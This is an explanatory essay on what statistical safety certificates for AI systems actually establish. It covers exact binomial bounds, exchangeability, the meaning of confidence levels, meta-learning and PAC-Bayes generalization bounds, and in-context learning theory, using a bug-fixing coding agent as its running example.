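# What safety guarantees conditional on a task distribution actually certify

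## What a statistical safety guarantee says

A statistical safety guarantee is an upper limit on how often a system fails, calculated from a sample of tests. Drug researchers use such limits for side effects that no patient in a trial had. Developers of machine-learning systems need them because nobody can tell from a large neural network's parameters what it will do, so developers have to rely heavily on testing. The limit holds only under assumptions about where the tests came from. A *certificate* is the limit together with those assumptions.

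Suppose a company wants a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs software on its own, to fix reported bugs. An evaluator draws 200 bug reports independently from one source, gives each to the agent once and checks every fix. If the agent never fails, the evaluator can state with 99% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 2.3%.

In that statement, the *system* is one fixed version of the agent, including its prompt and tools. A *task* is one unit of work with its own inputs, conditions and measure of success. Here, each task consists of a bug report, the code it concerns and the check that decides whether the fix worked. The *loss* is a number for how badly a task went, which for pass-or-fail tasks is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The *task distribution* is the probability rule that the evaluator assumes generates the tasks, such as "pick at random from everything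 customers filed last year". The *risk* is the expected loss under that rule, which in this case is the probability of failure. The 200 reports are the *sample*, 2.3% is the *bound*, and 99% is the *confidence*, which has a narrower meaning than most people give it.

*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) builds a certificate from the same parts for systems that learn by trial and error. In its simplest example, an agent has to walk five steps along a track and slips off with probability $p$ at each step. Each value of $p$ is a different task, on which the agent succeeds with probability $(1-p)^5$. The user chooses an acceptable success rate. From 250 sampled tasks, with 1,000 runs on each, the method then gives a lower limit on the probability that the agent will reach that rate on the next task. The task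 distribution can be completely unknown, as long as the sampled tasks and the next task all come from it. Bounds in meta-learning, where a system learns from many tasks how to adapt quickly to a new one, usually take the same form.

### Independent draws and shuffled ones

The arithmetic behind the 2.3% requires tasks to be *independent and identically distributed*, or i.i.d., meaning that each one is drawn separately from the same distribution. Rolls of a die are i.i.d. because the die stays the same and a six now doesn't change the chance of a six later. Daily temperatures are neither independent nor identically distributed, since a hot Tuesday tends to follow a hot Monday and July differs from January. Jacob Bernoulli needed the i.i.d. assumption for his law of large numbers, according to *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025), which describes the assumption as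 "very limited" but discusses whether it is still a good place to start.

*Exchangeability* is a weaker condition, under which every reordering of the sequence is equally likely. Cards from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent. An ace on the first card makes an ace on the second less likely, but "ace, then king" has the same probability as "king, then ace". *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes this case, sampling without replacement, and a less obvious one, the mixture. If you pick a coin at random from a drawer of differently bent coins and toss it 200 times, every ordering of the results is equally likely, but each result is evidence about the next because they all come from the same coin.

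The card case is harmless for the coding agent. If the evaluator picks 200 reports out of 10,000 without repeats, a bad agent is slightly less likely to pass them all than under independent draws, so the 2.3% figure still holds. The coin case can invalidate that figure. Suppose the agent depends on a library that is broken on half of all days, and the agent fails every task on those days. An evaluator who runs all 200 tasks on a day when the library works can get an exchangeable record with no failures from an agent whose failure rate is 50%.

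Exchangeability still limits the chance that an agent passes 200 tasks and then fails the next one. If the agent fails exactly one of 201 exchangeable tasks, that failure is equally likely to be in any of the 201 positions, so the chance that it passes the first 200 and fails the last is at most 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. This is the probability of the whole sequence, calculated before seeing any results, not the failure rate of an agent that has already passed 200 tasks.

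Running the same task many times also breaks independence. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that if the aim is to bound the outcome of a single future run, each run in the sample needs a fresh task. Suppose the evaluator had used 20 bug reports, ten times each. In the worst case, where the agent always responds to the same report in the same way, the 200 runs provide only as much information as 20, and the bound rises from 2.3% to about 21%. State left over from earlier runs can also make runs dependent, which is why the protocol in *CORE-RL* (2026) resets the simulator to a fresh random state before every episode.

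*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines selected zero or near-zero results reported by AI developers. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks on which the model had 30 tries each. Neither count can go directly into a formula for independent trials, and a "0%" with no denominator supports no bound. The audit used the earliest suitable document for each developer, so it can't show how common these reporting practices are.

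### Two hundred tasks, no failures

If the agent's true failure rate is $p$, it passes any one task with probability $1-p$. Because the tasks are independent, it passes $n$ in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. An agent that fails 5% of the time would pass 200 tasks in a row about once in 28,500 attempts. At a failure rate of 1% the chance is 13%, and at 0.1% it is 82%.

The evaluator now chooses a tolerance for error, $\delta$, here 1%, and asks which failure rate would make a clean record exactly that improbable:

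$$(1-p)^n = \delta, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1-\delta^{1/n}.$$

With $n = 200$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this comes to 0.0228. Any agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 1% chance of producing the record the evaluator saw.

The bound is close to $3/n$ at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three, and close to $4.6/n$ at 99%. Halving the bound therefore takes about twice as many tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the bound for public collections of harmful prompts. At 95% confidence, it is 0.57% after no harmful outputs in 520 prompts and 0.14% after none in 2,100, the largest collection the paper covers. Getting the bound below 0.1% takes 2,995 test cases without an error, as Mandap and colleagues (2026) calculate for a detector of AI-written text in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text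 Screening*.

When there are some failures, the same idea gives the exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, introduced. For $k$ failures in $n$ tasks, the upper limit is the value of $p$ at which the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer failures is exactly $\delta$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=\delta.$$

If the coding agent had failed one task out of 200, its limit would have been about 3.3%. A two-sided version of the bound splits $\delta$ between an upper and a lower limit, which would raise the original 2.3% limit to 2.6%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-sided version to a language model that answers one fixed prompt repeatedly. The equation is the same as the coding agent's, but the distribution is over the model's possible responses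 to that prompt rather than over tasks, so the bound applies only to that prompt.

The method is called "exact" because it uses the true binomial probabilities instead of an approximation that needs large samples. The name is slightly misleading, since the actual confidence is usually higher than the stated one because failures come in whole numbers, as *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) explains. In the coding agent example, a test of 200 tasks can never produce a limit below 2.3%, so the procedure is never wrong for an agent whose true failure rate is below that. For an agent that fails 3% of the time, it is wrong only when the test finds no failures, which happens 0.23% of the time.

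### What the 99% is about

Clopper and Pearson defined their percentage as the share of repeated samples in which the stated limits are correct. Confidence is therefore a property of the testing procedure. If the evaluation were repeated many times, with new random tasks each time, at least 99% of the resulting bounds would be true. The bound from any one evaluation is either true or false. Greenland and colleagues make the same point about confidence intervals in general in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (2016), and add that even the long-run figure depends on all the assumptions being correct.

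The 99% confidence level is not the probability that the agent's failure rate is below 2.3%. That would be a *posterior probability*, a degree of belief after seeing the evidence, and the test alone can't supply it. Suppose an evaluator tests 100,000 candidate agents on 200 tasks each, and 99,000 of them fail 3% of the time while 1,000 fail 0.1% of the time. About 224 of the bad agents and 819 of the good ones will pass every task. Roughly one clean record in five then belongs to an agent that fails more than 2.3% of the time, yet the 99% guarantee still holds because fewer than 1% of the bad agents passed. If all 100,000 agents were bad, every certificate based on a clean record would be false.

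A posterior probability depends on what someone believed before seeing the data. A person who initially considered every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely would end up about 99% sure that the coding agent's failure rate is below 2.3%, which is probably one reason the mistake persists. But that person also started with even odds that the agent fails more than half its tasks, which is an odd belief about a product that is about to ship.

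Experienced people make this mistake too. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals read statistical results. About a dozen of the studies dealt with confidence intervals. Common errors included reading the confidence level as the probability that the true value lies inside the interval, and more experienced people did not consistently do better. Jerzy Neyman, who developed the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s, saw them as guides to action and did not claim that they measure belief. On his view, a company that always follows a valid 99% procedure will act on a false bound at most 1% of the time, whatever it believes about any one agent.

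This long-run reading also explains why the evaluator must fix the number of tasks in advance, a condition that Mandap and colleagues attach to the formula. Someone who keeps testing until there are 200 successes in a row will eventually get them. An agent that fails 3% of the time needs about 15,000 tasks on average to produce such a streak, and the last 200 results then look the same as 200 successes in a test whose length was fixed in advance.

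### The certificate as a conditional

Written out, the coding agent's certificate is this:

If the 200 tasks are independent draws from one source, the evaluator chose the number of tasks beforehand, and the checks catch every failure, then we can say with 99% confidence that this version of the agent fails at most 2.3% of tasks from that source. This means the method used to calculate the limit gives a wrong one at most 1% of the time.

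Customers do not appear in it. To say anything about next month's bug reports, the evaluator needs a further "if": that those reports come from the same source as the 200. No amount of testing on the original source can establish this. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to step in. They conclude that the failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, on the same kind of roads, and then note that other drivers might become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. (Their "probably" is also weaker than it sounds. If each mile counts as an independent trial, the confidence is about 63%, and reaching 95% would take some three million miles.)

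The same test data can support very different guarantees under different assumptions. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four milestones that an agent must pass in order, and a test in which the agent failed all ten attempts at each milestone. They ask how many attempts the agent could make in deployment while its chance of finishing the whole task stays at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but 10 if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed.

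The evaluator could also report only that the agent passed these 200 tasks, without mentioning their source. In *New Report* (2026), NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", or performance on a fixed list of questions, from "generalized accuracy", or performance on the wider population of questions like them. The 2.3% is a claim of the second kind, which has wider error margins because it has to allow for chance in which questions were chosen.

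### Averages, every input, and models of the world

A bound on risk is a bound on an average over a distribution. The coding agent can satisfy it and still fail on every bug report about time zones, for example, if such reports make up less than 2.3% of the source. "Guarantee" can also have a much stricter meaning, that the system behaves correctly on *every* input in some set.

Researchers who verify neural networks prove claims of that strict kind. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition in which a typical problem consists of a network that reads handwritten digits, one image, and a small amount by which the image may change. The software must either prove that no permitted change alters the network's answer or produce a change that does. Nobody samples anything, so there is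 no task distribution or confidence level, and a single counterexample disproves the claim, however rare it is. However, someone must define the set of inputs precisely, which is easy for small changes to an image but which nobody knows how to do for every bug report that a customer might file. The proofs can also depend on a small assumption, because many verification methods treat arithmetic as exact, while real networks run on rounded numbers. The organisers tightened their rules in 2026 because a rounding allowance could make a proof and a counterexample to it both count as correct.

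A proof about what a system does to its surroundings also requires a mathematical model of those surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues propose proving that an AI system meets a safety specification for all inputs, relative to a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. For the coding agent, such a proof might show that no sequence of its commands can delete the customer database, given a description of the servers and their access rights. If the description leaves out an old backup script that the agent can trigger, the agent could still delete the database by running that script, even though the theorem is true.

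## Meta-learning bounds and their assumption about how tasks are drawn

Meta-learning theory assumes that all tasks, past and future, come from the same probability distribution. That distribution can be almost anything and nobody has to know it, so the theory needs no model of the world. Under this assumption, researchers prove that a system that has learned well on enough tasks will probably learn well on new ones. The coding agent's 2.3% depends on the same assumption, but the agent was finished before its test began. The evidence about a meta-learner comes from the same tasks it learned from, and it saw only a limited number of examples of each, so a bound has to account for both.

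### Baxter's environment of tasks

Jonathan Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000) introduced the framework that most later work uses. In his model, a task is a whole learning problem, such as telling one person's face from all others. Each task is represented by a probability distribution $P$ over pairs of an input and its correct answer. The *environment* is the set of all possible tasks together with a distribution $Q$ over them. In a face-recognition environment, for example, $Q$ puts nearly all its probability on problems about faces.

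Suppose the company's coding agent now learns the conventions of each customer's code from bugs that people have already fixed in it. Each task is to learn to fix bugs in one customer's code, the examples are that customer's old bug reports with their fixes, and $Q$ is the rule that determines which customers turn up.

The data arrive in two stages. First, $n$ tasks come independently from $Q$, and then each task supplies $m$ independent examples. The learner sees the $n \times m$ examples but never $Q$ or the tasks' own distributions. It uses the examples to choose a *hypothesis space* $H$, which is a set of candidate predictors. When a new task comes along, the learner will search only within $H$, so a good $H$ is small but contains a good predictor for almost any task in the environment. Baxter measures the quality of $H$ by

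$$R_Q(H) = \mathbb{E}_{P \sim Q}\Big[\inf_{h \in H} R_P(h)\Big],$$

where $R_P(h)$ is the risk of predictor $h$ on task $P$. In words, take the lowest risk that $H$ allows on each task and average it over the environment. The version that the learner can calculate, $\hat R(H)$, is the average over the $n$ training tasks of the lowest error that any predictor in $H$ makes on that task's $m$ examples.

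Baxter's Theorem 2 connects the two. Assume that losses lie between 0 and 1, and pick an accuracy $\varepsilon$ and an error probability $\delta$. If

$$n \ge \max\left\{\frac{256}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{8\,C^*}{\delta},\ \frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\right\} \quad\text{and}\quad m \ge \max\left\{\frac{256}{n\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{8\,C_n}{\delta},\ \frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\right\},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis space $H$ in the family under consideration satisfies

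$$R_Q(H) \le \hat R(H) + \varepsilon.$$

$C^*$ and $C_n$ are *capacities*. The capacity of a collection is the number of representatives needed for every member to lie within $\varepsilon/32$ of one of them, under the worst-case distribution. $C^*$ is the capacity of the collection of hypothesis spaces, scored on whole tasks, and $C_n$ is the capacity of the collection of predictors that a learner could use on the $n$ training tasks.

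The bound has to hold for every $H$ because the learner picks $H$ after seeing the data and probably picks one that happened to do well. A bound for a single $H$ fixed in advance would not cover that choice. The theorem bounds only an average, so it permits terrible results on some tasks, as Baxter points out. It also concerns the best predictor in $H$. Finding that predictor on a new task takes more examples from that task, and Baxter bounds how many in a separate theorem.

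### Concentration within tasks and across tasks

The proof uses an intermediate quantity, the lowest true risk on each of the $n$ sampled tasks, averaged over those tasks. Baxter shows that the training error is close to this average and that the average is close to $R_Q(H)$, where each claim fails with probability at most $\delta/2$.

Both parts use *Hoeffding's inequality*, which limits how far an average of independent quantities can stray from its expected value. Take $n$ independent quantities between 0 and 1. Let $\hat\mu$ be their observed average and $\mu$ the average of their expected values. Then

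$$\Pr(\mu - \hat\mu \ge \varepsilon) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

For the average to move much, many of the quantities would have to be off in the same direction. If they are independent, the chance of that shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows.

For the step within tasks, Baxter imagines a second set of $m$ examples for every task. If a predictor's error on the real examples is far from its true risk, it is probably also far from its error on the imaginary ones, so it is enough to show that the two errors rarely differ by much. Baxter pairs each real example with an imaginary one from the same task and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Swapping leaves all the probabilities unchanged because both examples come from the same task. The difference between the two errors is then a sum of terms whose signs are set by independent coin tosses, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability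 that such a sum is large. There may be infinitely many predictors, so Baxter applies the inequality to a finite list of representatives and adds up their chances of failure, which brings capacity into the formula.

For the step across tasks, Baxter treats each task as a single data point whose value is the lowest risk achievable on it with $H$. The $n$ values are independent draws with expected value $R_Q(H)$, so the earlier argument applies again with tasks in place of examples.

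Independence lets the errors cancel, but 150 branches of one bank that share the same code would not be independent, just as repeated runs of one bug report are not.

The assumption that tasks have the same distribution plays a different role, since Hoeffding's inequality does not require it. Suppose an evaluator draws 100 customers at random from a list of banks and 100 from a list of game studios. The draws are independent, so the inequality holds and bounds the agent's average risk over an even mix of banks and studios. If next year's customers are nearly all game studios, and the agent is much worse at games, the bound will still be correct for the even mix but will be a poor guide to next year's risk. The proof needs every sampled task *and the future task* to come from $Q$ because only then is the average over the sampled sources also the expected risk on the next task. The requirement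 is weaker within tasks, where the two examples in a swapped pair must have the same distribution, but examples from different tasks need not, and Baxter notes that they don't.

### Why the theorem requires 130,000 tasks

Take $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, and let both capacities be 1, the smallest possible value. Then the condition on tasks is

$$n \ge 25{,}600 \times \log 160 \approx 130{,}000,$$

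and each task needs 6,400 examples, which makes about 830 million examples in all. If an evaluator instead tests one fixed system and knows its exact risk on each sampled task, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same accuracy and confidence with

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} \approx 150.$$

A capacity of 1 means that the family effectively has a single member, so the learner has nothing to choose. Almost the whole gap, a factor of nearly 870, therefore comes from the method of proof. Hoeffding's requirement grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the permitted error quadruples the number of tasks. Baxter halves it three times, to share it between the two steps, to introduce the imaginary second sample, and to replace neighbours with representatives. Comparing two random samples with each other, instead of one sample with a fixed truth, adds another factor of 4, and slack in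 the last calculation adds a factor of 2. These factors multiply to 512. The rest comes from the logarithm, which contains $8/\delta$ instead of $1/\delta$ because the proof has to allow for more possible failures.

The 6,400 examples per task have a better justification. In Baxter's setting, the same examples are used to select the best predictor for a task and to measure its error, so the measured error is too low on average. With ten examples and thousands of predictors, some predictor will probably fit by luck, and only a large $m$ rules that out. An evaluator who tests a finished system doesn't have this problem and needs only one example per task. For each of 150 randomly drawn customers, the agent studies some old fixes and then attempts one new bug report. Each result is a noisy but unbiased measurement of the average risk, and Hoeffding's inequality already accounts for the noise.

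Real families of hypothesis spaces have capacities far above 1. Baxter applies the theory to neural networks that compute features shared by all tasks. For a feature network with 1,000 adjustable weights, his capacity estimate (with its smoothness constant set to 1) raises the requirement to about 380 million tasks. The requirement is much lower when the training error is zero, because it then grows with $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. With a capacity of 1, the number of tasks falls from 130,000 to about 6,500, and the number of examples per task falls from 6,400 to 320.

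Nobody would use Theorem 2 to certify a product. It is useful because it shows what generalization to new tasks depends on, and that learning many related tasks together can reduce the number of examples each task needs.

### PAC-Bayes bounds and the price of choosing

Capacity charges the learner for everything it *could* have chosen. PAC-Bayes bounds charge it for how far its actual choice departs from a preference stated in advance, which is often much cheaper. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning a small error with high probability.)

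The *prior* $\pi$ is a probability distribution over predictors that someone fixes before seeing the data. The *posterior* $\rho$ is the distribution that the learner settles on afterwards, and the system makes each prediction with a predictor drawn at random from $\rho$. Despite the names, the prior does not have to be anybody's real belief, and the bound holds even if it is a bad guess. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

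$$KL(\rho\,\|\,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho}\left[\log\frac{\rho(h)}{\pi(h)}\right],$$

which is zero if the learner keeps the prior and grows as it shifts weight onto predictors that the prior considered unlikely. A standard form of the bound, due to McAllester, states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every posterior at once,

$$R(\rho) \le \hat R(\rho) + \sqrt{\frac{KL(\rho\,\|\,\pi) + \log\frac{1}{\delta} + \log n + 2}{2n-1}}.$$

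If the company tried 1,000 prompts for its coding agent on the 200 sampled bug reports and shipped one that passed on all of them, the 2.3% figure would no longer be valid, because one of 1,000 mediocre prompts might pass by luck. With a prior that gives every prompt equal weight and a posterior that puts all its weight on the chosen prompt, the penalty is $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$. The bound at 99% confidence is then 22%, compared with 17% for a prompt fixed in advance. The selection adds only five percentage points here, but the 17% bound is already poor.

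Pentina and Lampert (2014), in *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning*, extended the idea to Baxter's environment. They noticed that a meta-learner can carry the prior itself from old tasks to new ones. Suppose each task needs a list of numerical weights, and the best weights are similar across tasks. A prior centred on the typical weights lets the learner handle a new task with a small adjustment, and therefore a small penalty. But the learner has to find that centre from data, and a PAC-Bayes prior cannot depend on the data that the bound uses.

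Their solution was to add another level. A *hyperprior* is a distribution over priors, fixed before any task arrives. After seeing $n$ tasks, the learner replaces it with a *hyperposterior*, which favours priors that worked well. For a new task, the system draws a prior from the hyperposterior and trains on the task's examples to get a posterior. The bound covers the expected loss after that training. With $m$ examples per task, it has the form

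$$\text{risk on new tasks} \le \text{training error} + \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n} + \frac{1}{n\sqrt m}\right)KL_{\text{env}} + \frac{1}{n\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^n KL_i + c.$$

Here $KL_{\text{env}}$ measures how far the hyperposterior moved from the hyperprior, $KL_i$ measures how far the posterior for task $i$ moved from the prior, and $c$ depends only on $n$, $m$ and $\delta$. The proof again has one step across tasks and one within them. If the number of tasks grows without limit but each has few examples, only the average within-task penalty remains. If the number of examples per task grows without limit but there are few tasks, only the environment penalty remains, because the learner knows those tasks perfectly but still can't tell what other tasks are like.

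The learner can calculate every term on the right-hand side, so it can choose the hyperposterior that minimizes the bound. The bound can still be large. With 200 tasks, unlimited examples, 99% confidence and both kinds of penalty at zero, $c$ alone adds 38 percentage points.

Seven years later, Farid and Majumdar (2021), in *Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning via PAC-Bayes and Uniform Stability*, argued that existing bounds for meta-learning were either very hard to compute or close to vacuous even on toy problems, and that earlier papers did not report numerical values. They kept PAC-Bayes for the step across tasks but used *uniform stability* within them. A learning procedure is stable if replacing one training example barely changes its losses. Meta-learning aims for systems that adapt in a few small steps, and such systems are stable almost automatically because a few steps give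 any one example little influence. Their bounds were considerably tighter on two small problems. On larger ones they could not get useful values, so they reweighted the terms of the bound and used the result to guide training, which gave up the guarantee.

In earlier PAC-Bayes work, a system could transfer experience from old tasks to new ones only through a prior over models. *More Flexible PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning by Learning Learning Algorithms* (Zakerinia, Behjati and Lampert, 2024) removes this restriction with bounds that cover a learner that selects the whole learning algorithm to use on future tasks.

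### Fast rates

Hoeffding's inequality allows for as much variation as a system that fails half the time would show. Over 200 tasks, that system's failure count typically varies by about 7 either way, compared with about 1.4 for a system that fails 1% of the time. This is why the inequality only limits the coding agent's failure rate to 10.7% after 200 successes, although the exact calculation gives 2.3%. *Fast-rate* bounds use the smaller variation at low failure rates, so their excess over the observed error shrinks like $1/n$ when errors are rare, instead of the usual $1/\sqrt n$.

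They do so by measuring the gap between observed error $q$ and true risk $p$ with a different yardstick,

$$\text{kl}(q\,|\,p) = (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p} - q\log\frac{p}{q},$$

and limiting it to $\big(KL(\rho\,\|\,\pi) + \log(2\sqrt n/\delta)\big)/n$. One then solves for the largest $p$ that satisfies the limit. For the coding agent with a prompt fixed in advance, this gives 3.9% where McAllester's form gave 17%. For the winner among 1,000 prompts, it gives 7.2% where McAllester's form gave 22%.

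*Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes* (Zakerinia and Lampert, 2025) proves bounds of this kind for tasks with unequal amounts of data. Earlier fast-rate bounds required every task to have the same number of examples, which is rarely true of real customers. The paper's meta-learning bound applies the yardstick twice, first to bound the true risk on the training tasks and then to extend that bound to the environment. When risks are small, the excess shrinks like $1/m + 1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt m + 1/\sqrt n$.

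They also tested how much tighter the limits on the average error rate become, using an image classifier with about 5.5 million parameters. They divided CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, into tasks that each contain three of its ten categories. The limit fell from 30.7% to 27.0%. On CIFAR-100, where the classifier makes more mistakes, it fell only from 59.5% to 59.1%. These limits are for new pictures from the tasks on which the classifier had trained, so the experiment tests only the part of the theory that concerns generalization within tasks.

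When some tasks have more data than others, it is also less obvious which average to bound. Zakerinia and Lampert distinguish a "task-centric" risk, in which every task counts equally, from a "sample-centric" one, in which tasks with more data count for more. If one large customer files half of all bug reports and the agent handles them badly, the sample-centric risk may be high even though the agent serves the average customer well. A certificate therefore has to specify which risk it bounds.

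Other researchers use information theory to measure how much the learned parameters reveal about the training data. Wen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Meta-Learning Generalization*, list older bounds that shrink like $1/\sqrt n + 1/\sqrt m$ and derive ones that shrink like $1/\sqrt{nm}$, or $1/(nm)$ in favourable cases. These faster rates don't show that more examples can make up for too few tasks, because they leave out the information terms in the numerators. A million bug reports from one customer reveal nothing about how customers differ. The bounds also limit only the *expected* gap between training error and true risk, averaged over training sets, so they have no confidence level, unlike the coding agent's certificate.

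Since Baxter's work, the bounds have become tighter, easier to compute and applicable to more kinds of learner. But Wen and colleagues still draw their tasks independently from one distribution, and Zakerinia and Lampert still assume that training and future tasks are i.i.d. samples from one environment. No bound can establish that this assumption holds.

### Language models as meta-learners

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. Given five customer complaints, each labelled with the department that should handle it, a model can usually assign a sixth. This is *in-context learning*, and it closely fits the definition of meta-learning. We can write the model as a function $f(D, x)$ of a set of examples $D$ and a new input $x$. Fixing $D$ gives a predictor from inputs to answers, so the model turns data sets into predictors, as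 a learning algorithm does. Pretraining selected this algorithm by exposing the model to many data sets. In Baxter's terms, each pretraining prompt is a task, and the examples in it are that task's data.

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) uses this correspondence to split a model's error into two parts. The *Bayes gap* is the model's distance from the best possible strategy, which is to work out from the examples how likely each candidate task is and average the candidates' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. More pretraining can reduce this gap. The *posterior variance* is the error that even the best strategy makes because a few examples don't settle which task it is facing. Only more examples in the prompt can reduce this error.

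For a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention, they show that the Bayes gap shrinks roughly like

$$(nm)^{-2\alpha/(d+2\alpha)} + \frac1n$$

with $n$ pretraining prompts of $m$ examples each, where $d$ is the dimension of an example and $\alpha$, at most 1, describes how smoothly the ideal prediction changes with the examples. The $1/n$ term does not depend on $m$, so longer prompts can't replace more tasks here either. This result needs test tasks from the pretraining distribution. The model trains on independent prompts from a mixture of task types, and the bound is an average over new prompts from the same mixture.

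Their theorem about posterior variance is less restrictive in one respect, since it holds for each task type in the mixture separately. The ideal strategy identifies the right type exponentially fast as examples accumulate. Part of the remaining error is proportional to

$$\frac{1-a}{a}\,e^{-Dk/2},$$

where $a$ is the share of the right type in pretraining, $k$ is the number of examples in the prompt, and $D$ measures how much each example helps to rule out the wrong types. If $D$ is 1, a type that made up one in a thousand pretraining prompts needs about 14 more examples than a type that made up half of them. As $a$ approaches zero the expression grows without limit, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a type that was absent from pretraining. A third theorem allows the inputs to change between pretraining and use, but it keeps the distribution of tasks the same.

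Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, observe that existing theory often assumes test tasks are new draws from the pretraining task distribution. Their main bounds make the same assumption. In these bounds, the error from seeing only $n$ tasks shrinks like $n^{-1/s}$, where $s$ is greater than 2 and measures how varied the tasks are. If $s$ is 10, halving this error takes about a thousand times as many tasks. They also prove bounds for test tasks from a different distribution, which add a term for the mismatch.

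*Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) and *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity* (2026) both derive bounds that assume training and test tasks come from the same distribution. In both, pretraining on many tasks teaches the model what the tasks have in common, while the prompt has to supply whatever is particular to the new one. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* states that its theory does not model natural language directly. Neither do the other results, whose tasks are mathematical functions that the model has to estimate from examples. Most of these theorems give rates with unspecified constants, so nobody can turn those rates into a percentage for a certificate.

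In-context learning can generalize further than the theorems guarantee. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on linear functions and varied the diversity of the training functions. With low diversity, the models learned in context only on functions from the pretraining distribution. Above a certain level of diversity, they switched to a solution that worked for all linear functions, including kinds missing from training. So models can sometimes generalize even when training and test tasks don't share the distribution that the proofs require. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that test tasks still can't be totally unrelated to pretraining tasks, because no learner can do well on every conceivable task.

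A company whose coding agent learns from its prompt can get a certificate without these theorems. It can treat the trained model as a fixed system, draw 200 new customers at random, put a few of each customer's old fixes into the prompt and test the agent on one new bug report from each. If the agent passes all 200 tests, the 2.3% limit applies to its average failure rate over customers, old fixes and new reports chosen in the same way. This holds regardless of how the model acquired in-context learning or what its pretraining data looked like. The company now has to assume that future customers come from the same source as the 200, rather than that test tasks resemble pretraining tasks. That is usually easier to investigate, because the company can at least see who its customers are.

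## Averages, bad tasks and rare catastrophes

The 2.3% limit from testing the agent on 200 customers applies only to the average over customers. A particular customer cares more about whether the agent will work for them, and an average is a poor guide to that. Baxter's theorem also bounds only an average, but he uses Markov's inequality to limit how common very bad tasks can be.

### How many bad tasks an average allows

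Let $R$ be the average risk, and call a task bad if the risk on it is at least $\gamma$. If a share $s$ of all tasks is bad, those tasks alone add at least $s\gamma$ to the average. The other tasks can't add less than zero, so $s\gamma \le R$, or

$$\Pr_{P\sim Q}\left[R_P \ge \gamma\right] \le \frac{R}{\gamma}.$$

Baxter applies this to the lowest risk that $H$ allows on each task. His Theorem 2 then implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of bad tasks is at most $(\hat R(H)+\varepsilon)/\gamma$.

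For the coding agent, $R$ is at most 2.3%. So at most 4.6% of customers can have the agent fail on half or more of their bugs, and at most 23% can have it fail on a tenth or more. If a customer counts as badly served at a failure rate of 2%, the inequality allows all of them to be badly served. These limits can't be tightened using the average alone, because an agent that fails on half the bugs of 4.6% of customers and on no one else's has an average risk of 2.3%, and so does one that fails on a tenth of the bugs of 23% of customers and on no one else's.

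Suppose agent A fails on 2% of every customer's bugs, while agent B fails on every bug from 2% of customers and no others. For pass-or-fail outcomes, the average risk equals the chance of failing on a single new bug from a new customer, so it is 2% for both agents. But if the company promises every customer a success rate of at least 95%, agent A meets the promise for all customers, while agent B breaks it for 2% of them. However, after 50 bugs each, about 64% of agent A's customers have seen at least one failure, compared with 2% of agent B's.

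Schnitzer and colleagues match the guarantee to its use. A guarantee about the next episode suits one-off decisions, such as medical ones, where a single failure is unacceptable. By contrast, a robot that will work in the same warehouse for years can fail occasionally if it moves enough goods overall, so a guarantee about performance within a task suits it better.

### Certifying the share of good tasks

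Their method bounds the share of tasks on which a system meets a threshold. Let $J_M$ be the system's expected performance on task $M$, which for pass-or-fail outcomes is its success rate there. The user fixes a threshold $B$, and the quantity of interest is

$$S(B) = \Pr_{M \sim D}\left[J_M \ge B\right],$$

where $D$ is the task distribution. There are two layers of uncertainty. The evaluator sees only $n$ of the possible tasks, and on each of those sees only a limited number of runs, so even the success rates on the sampled tasks are uncertain.

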